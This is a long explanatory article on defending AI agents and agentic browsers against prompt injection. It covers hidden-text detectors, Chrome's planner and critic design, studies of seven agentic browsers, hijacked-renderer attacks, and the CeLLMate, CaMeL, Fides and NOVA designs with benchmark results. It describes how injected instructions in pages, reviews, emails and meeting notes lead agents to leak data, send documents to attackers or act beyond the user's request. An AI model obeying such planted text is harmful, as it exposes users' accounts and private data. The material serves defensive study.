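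Giving a model only pictures causes the same problems as Dangerzone's conversion, such as lost links and misread words, and it also removes the descriptions that websites supply for blind users. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid some of these losses by sending their models both the image and the extracted text of a PDF page, but hidden text can then reach the model. The model might notice the mismatch, as Claude and Codex did in the quiz, and still act on the hidden text.

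If software runs a safety check on a full-size screenshot and then shrinks it, the model receives an unchecked image. The check should come after the last conversion, and the model should receive exactly the pixels that passed. Even then, the model may be able to read faint text that the user can't.

### Comparing the picture with the text

A program can check whether the text matches the picture instead of discarding the text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages similar to ten known phrases, such as a request to give a paper a positive review. It then draws the small area where a suspicious passage should appear and runs text recognition on it. If words from the passage are missing from the picture, the tool reports them as hidden.

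The method does not depend on how someone hid the text. PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real documents known to contain one. It correctly ignored six documents whose instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms (about 0.09%) and no others.

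PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is limited evidence of its accuracy, because Murray found most of those documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which were also on the tool's list. In its standard setup, PhantomLint would probably miss the sixth problem in Howard's quiz, because a quadratic equation resembles none of those phrases. Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers. The tool found none, which could mean that the authors had removed them or that the tool missed some.

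The comparison also requires software that recognizes text about as well as a person does. The recognition software could read almost-white letters on a white page, which would have made hidden text seem visible, so Murray had the tool blur low-contrast areas first. The software also missed very small print and some non-English letters that a person could read, which caused the three false alarms.

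Speed is another limit. On a 2021 laptop, the tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds for each of the real documents, most of which were short. That may be fast enough for job applications or email attachments, but not for an agent that opens a new web page every few seconds.

Other detectors examine the PDF's structure, such as where its text is and how the file draws it. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Meta's PromptGuard filter, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the malicious files in the test set. A detector that used both the structure and the words caught 971 of the 973 malicious files, but also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones.

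The published accuracy figures imply that nearly all these false alarms involved harmless files made as counterparts to the malicious ones. The detector flagged about 8% of those counterparts and almost none of the ordinary files. Its false-alarm rate in an office would therefore depend on how many real documents have an unusual structure. A searchable scan, for example, has an invisible text layer that makes it searchable. Comparing that text with the words in the picture handles this case better, because the two match.

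The detector had also trained on files from the same generator. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left one hiding method out of training, the detector scored the malicious file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, worse than chance. They did not test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Showing the user what the model receives

A preview of the model's input works best when the user has chosen a single file. If Vertex AI Studio had displayed the shrunken image, a user could have spotted the added text. Someone about to submit a PDF could likewise check its extracted text. The preview has to show the actual input, because a second program that recreates it might produce something different. Firefox's developers made a similar mistake with the memory the browser shared with its decoders.

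Previews are much less useful when an agent opens dozens of pages by itself. Few people would read the text of every page, and they use the agent partly to avoid doing so. A preview also doesn't help with faint text, because the user would see the same image in which the text was too faint to notice.

### Instructions in plain sight

Even if the user and the model receive identical content, the model can follow a visible instruction in it. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found that Fellou, another agentic browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted the visible text of a page. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's website, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model without a further request.

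A system that reads only pictures therefore still needs a check on the words in them. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a lightweight check that extracts the visible text from a screenshot and looks for wording likely to prompt an action. In a larger study, *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare detectors across several forms of the same page. They built 38,675 pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

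The researchers kept a pair only if the injection was present in all four forms of the page: its HTML, a simplified text format called Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. The benchmark therefore tests instructions that remain when the page is converted to an image. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a set of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The detection rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report.

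| Detector | Form of the page | Injected pages detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 92.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83.2% | 28.1% |

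BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the general models received only a written prompt. Checking 1,000 pages of text with it costs about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But with a 6.1% false-alarm rate, an agent that took screenshots of 50 harmless pages would stop about three times.

Checking more than one form of a page catches more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, detected 73.7% of attacks with the single form that worked best, and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three text forms counted as a detection. The extra checks would probably also add false alarms, since each form produces its own.

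A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models an ordinary task on each attacked page and separately asked the same models whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had identified the attack in the separate test. Running this check before the page reaches the model doing the task might therefore have prevented about three quarters of these failures.

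Saxton's agents refused every planted instruction, but Saxton calls such a refusal "a behaviour, not a control". On Saxton's home system, once an agent has read a web page, software outside the model blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the task.

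## Browsers with built-in AI agents

An agentic browser is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click, type and move between sites for its user. Saxton's rule of blocking every action once an agent has read a web page would make such an agent useless, because it has to read pages to act on them. The agent usually works with the user's logins, so a successful injection could affect their email, bank or shopping accounts.

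### Why a useful agent crosses site boundaries

The same-origin policy and site isolation keep one website's scripts away from another's data, but neither restricts the user, who can copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form. As Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), this does not violate the same-origin policy because the user authorised the transfer. The policy targets transfers that software makes by itself.

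An AI agent in a browser uses websites as a person would. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to email someone a summary of a news article. The agent reads the article in one tab, sends it to a language model and writes the email in a Gmail tab. No script from the news site accesses Gmail, so the same-origin policy does not block any of these steps.

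The agent also keeps a record of what it has read, and the model still has that record when the agent opens the next site. If that site contains an injected instruction, the agent may hand over data that the site's own scripts could not have read.

A developer could avoid this by running the agent in a sandbox with none of the user's logins. Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, acknowledges in a personal blog post, *AI Injection Attacks*, that a misled agent could do little damage there. But it also couldn't book a restaurant, order flowers or email the user's wife a reminder, and Lawrence expects most people to find it much less appealing. An agent with the logins has all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, so under that rule it needs supervision.

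### Chrome's planner, critic and origin sets

Google published its own solution in December 2025, shortly before it released an agent for Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner, the model that decides what the agent does next. Because the planner reads web pages, Google assumes that injections can mislead it despite its training, and puts other checks between the planner and the browser.

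One of these is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic. It receives metadata about each action the planner proposes but no unfiltered web content, so instructions injected into a page cannot reach it directly. It approves an action only if the action serves the user's request. The idea comes partly from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents that handle untrusted data.

Chrome's design limits which origins the agent can use in each session. The agent can read pages from "read-only" origins, and can also click and type on pages from "read-writable" ones. A gating function without access to web content determines which origins are relevant to the task. This limits where stolen data can go, because the agent can pass it only to read-writable origins.

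Suppose a user asks for a plain white T-shirt for under $20. The planner proposes opening a clothing shop's website, and a variant of the critic judges whether the shop is relevant. If the planner wrote the web address itself, Chrome also checks that the address is known and public, because a misled model could hide private data in an address it made up.

The shop's page includes an advert in a frame from another origin. In the full design, Chrome does not send the advert to the planner because it is unrelated to the task. The planner does receive the customer reviews, which are part of the shop's own page even though strangers wrote them. A classifier also scans the page for injected instructions and can stop the agent from acting on them.

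Suppose one review contains an instruction to collect the user's recent emails, and the classifier misses it. A misled planner might propose opening the user's email site. The gating function should block this, because buying a T-shirt doesn't require reading email. If the planner instead proposes posting a review on the shop's website, the agent already has permission to act there, so the critic has to reject the action because it doesn't serve the user's request. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

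Eventually the planner finds a suitable shirt and adds it to the cart. If the shop requires a login, Chrome asks the user for permission before its password manager signs in. The model has no direct access to the stored password. At the payment page, the agent should stop and ask the user to approve or complete the purchase.

Some of these checks follow fixed rules, while others depend on a model's judgement.

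| Check | What decides |
|---|---|
| Keeping the agent to permitted origins | Fixed rule |
| Permitting a new origin | A model that does not see web content |
| Restricting web addresses the planner writes | Fixed rule |
| Approving each action | The critic, a model that sees only metadata |
| Detecting injections on a page | A classifier |
| Asking before opening a banking or medical site | Fixed list of sensitive sites |
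| Asking before using a saved password | Apparently a fixed rule |
| Asking before a purchase or message | Largely a model's judgement |

The fixed rule about origins depends on the model choosing the right origins. If the gating function wrongly permits the email site, the browser will enforce the rule correctly and still let the agent access that site.

Chrome's first version was also simpler than the full design. It tracked only the read-writable origins, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more.

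### Chrome's agent during 2026

Google launched auto browse, Chrome's AI agent, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google's *The new era of browsing* describes how the agent can find items like those in a photograph and add them to a cart while staying within a budget.

More people and products gained access to these abilities during the year. Since July, Google's Gemini Spark agent has also been able to use Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials, if the user permits it, as Sood reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026). In October, Google extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India, on both computers and Android phones. Users there must still approve sensitive actions, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

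The published security design changed much less. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August article for businesses, describes the same critic, confirmations and limits on origins. Chrome's history now also labels the background pages the agent opened. Berschadski does not say whether Chrome has begun to track read-only origins.

In June, Google's Chrome guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents, also warned that attackers could manipulate agents through tools the agents trust (Montti, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, 2026). In September, Ofonagoro reported that malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge and three other products (*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, 2026). Limits on websites would not necessarily help against such extensions, since users add extensions to the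 browser themselves.

### Seven browsers and two test domains

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that some injections would succeed and examined what a misled agent could then do, rather than trying to invent sophisticated injections.

The researchers built simple websites on two domains and put harmless facts on them, such as which animals someone called Alice liked. An agent's answers therefore showed which pages and frames it had read. They asked each agent to summarise pages, use information from other tabs, type into forms and follow instructions on a page.

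| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Types into pages for the user | Followed the test instruction on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

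In four of the seven browsers, the agent could both read across origins and act, so a successful injection could let one site steal data from another. The researchers completed a theft only on Atlas, where a page and a frame embedded in it could each steal data from the other. A malicious advert that reads the surrounding page is the more realistic danger, because websites with private data often block other sites from framing them.

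The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused the test instruction because of their models' guardrails. Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish such refusals from limits in the browser's design. Firefox's agent receives the main page's text only after the user clicks a button, and it never receives the frames, so no injection can make it reveal their contents. Comet's agent does receive the frames, so a better injection than the simple one tested might succeed.

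Chrome's result is consistent with the simplified version of Google's design. Without a separate set of read-only origins, Chrome may have had no rule that kept an unrelated frame's content from reaching the model. In Edge, by contrast, Copilot could freely read the user's other tabs but could not act on web pages, which gave an attacker fewer ways to use what Copilot had read.

Some agents had access that most users would probably not expect. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every site, could also run its own scripts inside any page.

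Agents can also mix up information from different sites without any injection. Atlas, Chrome and Comet used facts from pages the user had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry that an agent might remember a telephone number from a fake bank website and later give it to the user as the real bank's number.

This study showed what a successful injection could reach but did not measure how often injections succeed. Wang and colleagues measured that in several browsers. In their tests, the agent first handled private information on one site, such as an airline's, then did an ordinary task on another, such as Reddit, where an attacker had left an instruction. The researchers used invented data and mostly imitation websites.

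The published results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models resist injection better, so the rates may now be much lower. But when the model failed in these tests, the browser's own boundary gave little protection.

Without an injection, the agents did not leak data between separately visited pages. But when a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page in a text box on that page, the agent copied the frame's data every time, even though no attacker was involved.

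Wang and colleagues also built a defence for BrowserOS called SOPGuard. It labels data with the origin it came from and carries the labels over to anything the model writes from that data. If the agent is about to enter labelled data on a different origin, the browser asks the user to approve it first. SOPGuard stopped every leak in their tests, added 2 to 6% to the running time and did not significantly reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. However, people often use an agent to move information between sites, so they may have to approve transfers often.

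### An agent behind a hijacked renderer

In these tests, the browsers' code worked correctly and only the model failed. Lee and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker has already hijacked some of the code. They examined two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions that add an agent or AI assistant. The most popular extension, Sider, had 6 million users.

The team assumed that the attacker had used a memory-safety bug to take over the renderer displaying the attacker's own page. This is reasonable because, by the team's count, researchers disclosed an average of at least one Chrome flaw allowing such a takeover every two months between 2023 and 2025.

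In an ordinary browser, the attacker normally needs another flaw to read the user's email in a different renderer. The agentic products seemed to preserve this protection, because they separated the renderers from the more privileged processes that receive the user's prompt, contact the model and direct the agent. But the renderers had to exchange messages with those processes to supply page content, and the developers trusted the messages too much.

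One root cause was that the privileged side did not check who had sent a prompt. A hijacked renderer could submit its own prompt as if the user had typed it. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not stop this, because the prompt did not arrive as part of a web page.

The other root cause was that renderers could obtain data the agent had stored, such as chat histories and the keys for the user's AI service. All nine products were vulnerable to at least one of the two attacks. The WebPilot extension escaped the prompt attack because its agent could only summarise pages, but it still exposed stored data. The researchers confirmed the results on an older version of Chromium with known bugs.

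Unlike the narrow requests that OpenSSH's monitor accepts, a prompt can cover anything the agent is able to do. An attacker who controls one renderer can therefore use the agent to act on other sites without escaping the renderer's sandbox.

Lee and colleagues offer four guidelines:

- **Verify where prompts come from.** The agent should accept them only from the panel where the user types. Chrome's browser process already attaches the true origin to each message, and a hijacked renderer cannot change it.
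- **Control access to stored data.** Renderers should not read the agent's storage directly. They should be able to request only items on a short list, such as the user's colour theme.
- **Send renderers as little as possible.** Sider gave them the key for the AI service just to check whether the service was available, which a privileged process could have done itself.
- **Preserve the user's prompt.** Text from web pages should not be able to override what the user asked for.

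Developers can follow most of this advice with ordinary privilege separation and a few fixed checks. Protecting the prompt is harder because the agent still has to read web pages. The researchers' guardrail keeps page content away from the planner and uses another model to compare each action with the user's request.

In tests with injected instructions, the guardrail cut the attackers' success rate from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in the Nanobrowser extension. In BrowserOS, keeping page content from the planner alone stopped 85 of 100 attacks, and the checking model stopped the rest. With the guardrail, BrowserOS completed 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 20%, while Nanobrowser's completion rate stayed about the same.

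These results give some support to Chrome's critic, which does a similar job, though Chrome's planner does read pages. However, each injection asked for only one action, and the attackers did not adapt to the guardrail. Lee and colleagues did not examine Chrome's agent, Atlas or Comet, so it is unclear whether those products make the same mistakes with messages.

BrowserOS fixed the reported flaws but also changed its design so that a server on the user's computer received the prompts. The researchers found that a website could send prompts to this server too, so an attacker no longer needed a memory-safety bug.

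### Missing isolation and late updates

An attacker is more likely to hijack a renderer if the browser's maker is slow to ship security fixes. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* warned that many agentic browsers used versions of Chromium that were missing weeks or months of security fixes. A prompt injection could lead the agent in such a browser to a page that exploits a bug Chrome had already fixed.

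The company found numerous flaws in several agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The agents automatically sent the user's cookies with their requests, so a malicious page could make an agent fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. In another test, a page made the agent log the user into the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information by mistake.

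Trail of Bits traces such attacks through four zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits and the wider internet. Each of the agent's tools moves data between some of these zones. In combination, the tools can give an agent all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so developers have to examine them together.

The company's simplest remedy is to run the tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, but this brings back the problem Lawrence describes. For the longer term, the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's chat. An agent that has read nothing from outside could contact any site. Once it has read from one origin, it could contact only that origin, and after reading from two or more, it could contact none.

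This rule does not depend on a model, but it would block the email about the news article, because the agent has to read one site and write on another. Chrome's origin sets allow such tasks by letting the agent use several relevant origins together, but Chrome then has to rely on a model to decide which origins are relevant.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

CeLLMate, a browser extension that works with any agent, tries to enforce fixed limits while still letting the agent work on several sites (Meng, Feng and colleagues, *CELLMATE*, 2025). The researchers started from the problem that a click on the same point of the screen may open an email or delete it. Blocking particular actions did not work well. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it reached the site through a search engine.

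When a click makes a purchase or deletes a file, the browser has to send the website's server a request with a definite meaning. CeLLMate checks these requests using an "agent sitemap", a list in which the website's developers explain what each important request does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The developers or another trusted party also write a set of possible permissions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50. A model reads this request, but no web pages, and selects the fewest permissions the task needs. These might include viewing the cart and placing an order of up to $50. The user confirms them, and the extension blocks everything else. It can also limit the number of orders, because otherwise a misled agent could place two for $49 each.

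Meng and colleagues tested CeLLMate's enforcement by replacing the agent with scripts that simulated an agent under an attacker's complete control. The scripts attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, including deleting a project and stealing access credentials. CeLLMate blocked all 12. This is stronger evidence than a test in which the model might have refused to carry out the attacks, although it covers only one website and only attacks that the permissions prohibited.

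A model still chooses the permissions. Three leading models selected the right ones for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories. For shopping tasks with details such as a price limit, they got both the permissions and the details right 81 to 97% of the time. The user's confirmation is therefore an important check.

CeLLMate added a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 to 16.02 seconds with it, an increase of 7 to 15% depending on the length of the sitemap. Agents usually spend much more time than that waiting for the model's responses. The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory.

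CeLLMate cannot check the content of a permitted action. If an agent is allowed to comment on GitLab, an injection could still make it put private information in a comment. The method also needs cooperation from websites, and the researchers had to write GitLab's sitemap by hand. It does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. CeLLMate is a browser extension and assumes that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests, so a user who has installed a malicious extension could not rely on it.

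### Layered defences and trained refusals

Google argues that no single defence will catch every injection, but that several together can make attacks difficult and costly. Suppose the classifier misses one injection in ten and the critic approves one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both.

The planner and the critic may make related mistakes, however, because Google built both with Gemini. The same misleading reason for an action might lead the planner to propose it and the critic to approve it. Keeping web pages from the critic reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the critic's decision depends on metadata about the planner's proposed action, and Chromium's guidelines treat a model's output as untrustworthy once the model has read untrusted content.

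Google also tests the agent with automated attacks, updates Chrome quickly and offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. These are good reasons to expect Chrome to improve, and to trust it more than a browser that falls months behind on updates. But Parker gives no success rates for the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

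Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the same-origin policy in some browsers is now only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. They expect models to improve but not to provide guarantees. They also do not want to rely on warnings, which people often ignore. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

The companies responded to the study differently, and the issue is far from settled. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the researchers. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. Chrome's developers applied a stricter standard to renderers when they built site isolation, assuming that attackers would keep finding bugs.

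The critics have the better argument about boundaries, because training and classifiers make a successful attack less likely, but only a limit outside the model restricts what the attacker gains from it. Chrome has some of these limits, so it is better protected than a browser that relies on refusals alone. Chrome's weakest point is that it still relies on a model to determine which sites belong to the task.

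A user can limit what an agent can access by running it in a separate browser profile. For example, a shopping agent in a profile logged in only to the shop could not open the user's email, even if every model in the system made a mistake.

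## Separating the planner from the model that reads the screen

Chrome's planner reads web pages, so Chrome relies on other checks, such as the critic, to limit the damage if a page misleads the planner. In a stricter design, the planner works only from the user's request, a second model reads untrusted content such as emails or web pages, and ordinary code carries out the plan.

### Willison's two models

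In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed this split for an assistant with access to its user's email. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools, for instance to send a message. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

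Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues commands to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction in the email cannot reach it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but the worst it can do is write a misleading summary.

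Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

Even so, Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a malicious summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

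### Control flow, data flow and CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged another flaw, found by researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

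The attacker has changed the agent's data flow but not its control flow. Control flow is which actions a program can take, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values reach those actions and conditions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds protection for data flow. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In the example, Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. These tags, called capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy that nothing written in the notes can change. The policy might allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

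The design also helps protect privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the company that runs the planner does not need to receive the user's emails. One drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

AgentDojo is a common test for such designs. It has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL's code, adapted to fit the test. The results support the claim for security but not for usefulness. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), compared with 59 for the rival defence.

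*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that undefended agents completed between 22.7% and 88.7% of the same tasks, depending on the model. Because that range is so wide, the 30% is hard to interpret without an undefended run of the same model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a fairer comparison on a different benchmark, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. The difficulty arises partly because the planner must write code to handle results it has no access to, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Stronger models seem to handle this better, and the loss may keep shrinking.

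### Fides

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Fides, which hides less from the planner than CaMeL does. CaMeL's planner writes a whole program at the start, while Fides's planner chooses one step at a time and can read any result from a trusted source. When a tool returns something untrusted, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

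Fides labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines two documents, the result is untrusted if either document was, and only people on both lists may read it. Before any important action, ordinary code checks that the decision to take it came from trusted data. If the action sends information, the code also checks that every recipient may read it.

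Some tasks depend on what the untrusted data contains. Suppose the user asks the agent to look through three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The planner can have the quarantined model check for a request and return only yes or no, which the planner then reads. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could cause a false calendar entry but could not give the planner a new instruction.

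Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | No defence | Policy checks alone | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
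| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. The policy checks stopped all of them, with or without Fides's variables. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded even against Fides, because the planner could open the variables. The checks therefore provide the security but reduce the agent's usefulness, and the variables recover some of that loss. They recovered more with a better model. With the policy checks off, using variables lowered usefulness by 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, a later OpenAI model.

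Some of the failures were by design. For example, many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and Fides blocks the resulting payment because the instruction came from an untrusted file.

### A plan for a screen nobody has seen

AgentDojo's tools have fixed meanings, so a call to "send email" always sends an email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks and types, and the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. CeLLMate's checks on browser requests avoid this problem, but desktop programs have no equivalent. Agents that work through the screen also normally take a new screenshot after every action to decide on the next one, which a planner cannot do if it is not allowed to see the screen.

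Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that screens are more predictable than they seem. The browser is either open or closed, for instance, and a website either shows a cookie notice or doesn't. A planner can therefore write a branch for each likely case before anything happens. Their method, NOVA, organises every part of the plan into three steps:

- **Observe:** a quarantined model describes the current screen.
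- **Verify:** a model compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, and returns "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN".
- **Act:** the interpreter follows the branch for that answer, and clicks or types.

Suppose the user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. A much simplified plan might look like this:

```
screen = describe("Which website is open in the browser?")
answer = compare(screen, "A weather website is open")

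if answer is OK:
    box = find("the website's own search box")
    click(box)
    type("Manchester monthly forecast", Enter)
else:
    press(Ctrl+L)      # selects the browser's address bar
    type("Manchester monthly weather forecast", Enter)
```

The planner writes all of this from the user's request alone. When the plan runs, the quarantined model describes the screen, and the comparison determines whether to search the open website or the web. If the plan searches the open website, the quarantined model also finds the search box and returns its coordinates, which go directly to the click. The planner never receives the description, the answer or the coordinates. If the website contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine, but the plan has no step for writing an email.

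A real plan needs many more branches. The browser might be closed, a cookie notice might cover the search box, or a click might miss its target. Foerster and colleagues put standard routines for such problems into the planner's general instructions, which leaves the planner to work on the task itself. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran, because it covered situations that did not arise.

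### Results on OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues first ran three agents without protection, allowing each up to 15 steps per task. Of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, the small open model UI-TARS solved 60, the larger open model OpenCUA solved 76, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109. They then tested each protected agent on the tasks that its model had solved without protection, and also ran UI-TARS with NOVA on all 339.

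| Protected agent | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, CaMeL without NOVA | The 60 it had solved | 6.7% | 18.3% | Not reported |
| UI-TARS, CaMeL with NOVA | The same 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA, CaMeL with NOVA | The 76 it had solved | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL with NOVA | The 109 it had solved | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
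| UI-TARS, CaMeL with NOVA | All 339 | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not reported |

The improvement from 18.3% to 58.3% is good evidence that the planning method matters, because the tasks, the model and the number of attempts were the same. All 60 tasks were ones the unprotected agent had solved, so the percentages measure how much of that agent's ability remained with the protection in place and are not ordinary OSWorld scores.

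The paper's headline result is that a frontier model retains up to 57% of its performance, measured on the 109 Claude tasks with five attempts allowed. With one attempt, which is all the unprotected agent had, the model retained 28.4%. Foerster and colleagues also report that small models improve by up to 19%, but this depends on three attempts. With one attempt at each of the 339 tasks, UI-TARS did slightly worse with protection (15.0%) than without it (17.7%).

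Results from several attempts are an upper bound because they count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. In practice, a system has to pick the successful attempt, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. A benchmark can also start each attempt from a clean state, while a failed attempt on a real computer may already have deleted a file or sent a message. The planner does not need to know about earlier failures, so a system could write several plans at once and choose the best before acting. However, the reported figures assume that it always chooses correctly.

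The unprotected baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% on OSWorld with 15 steps, but its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. That model dates from September 2025, and today's models would probably raise the unprotected scores much further. They should also write better plans. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and the weakest solved 4. Changing the model that read the screen made little difference, with results on the 60 UI-TARS tasks ranging from 65.0% to 68.3%.

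Planning in advance also used relatively few tokens. CaMeL with NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step. The Fides version solved about as many tasks with five attempts (66.7% of the 60).

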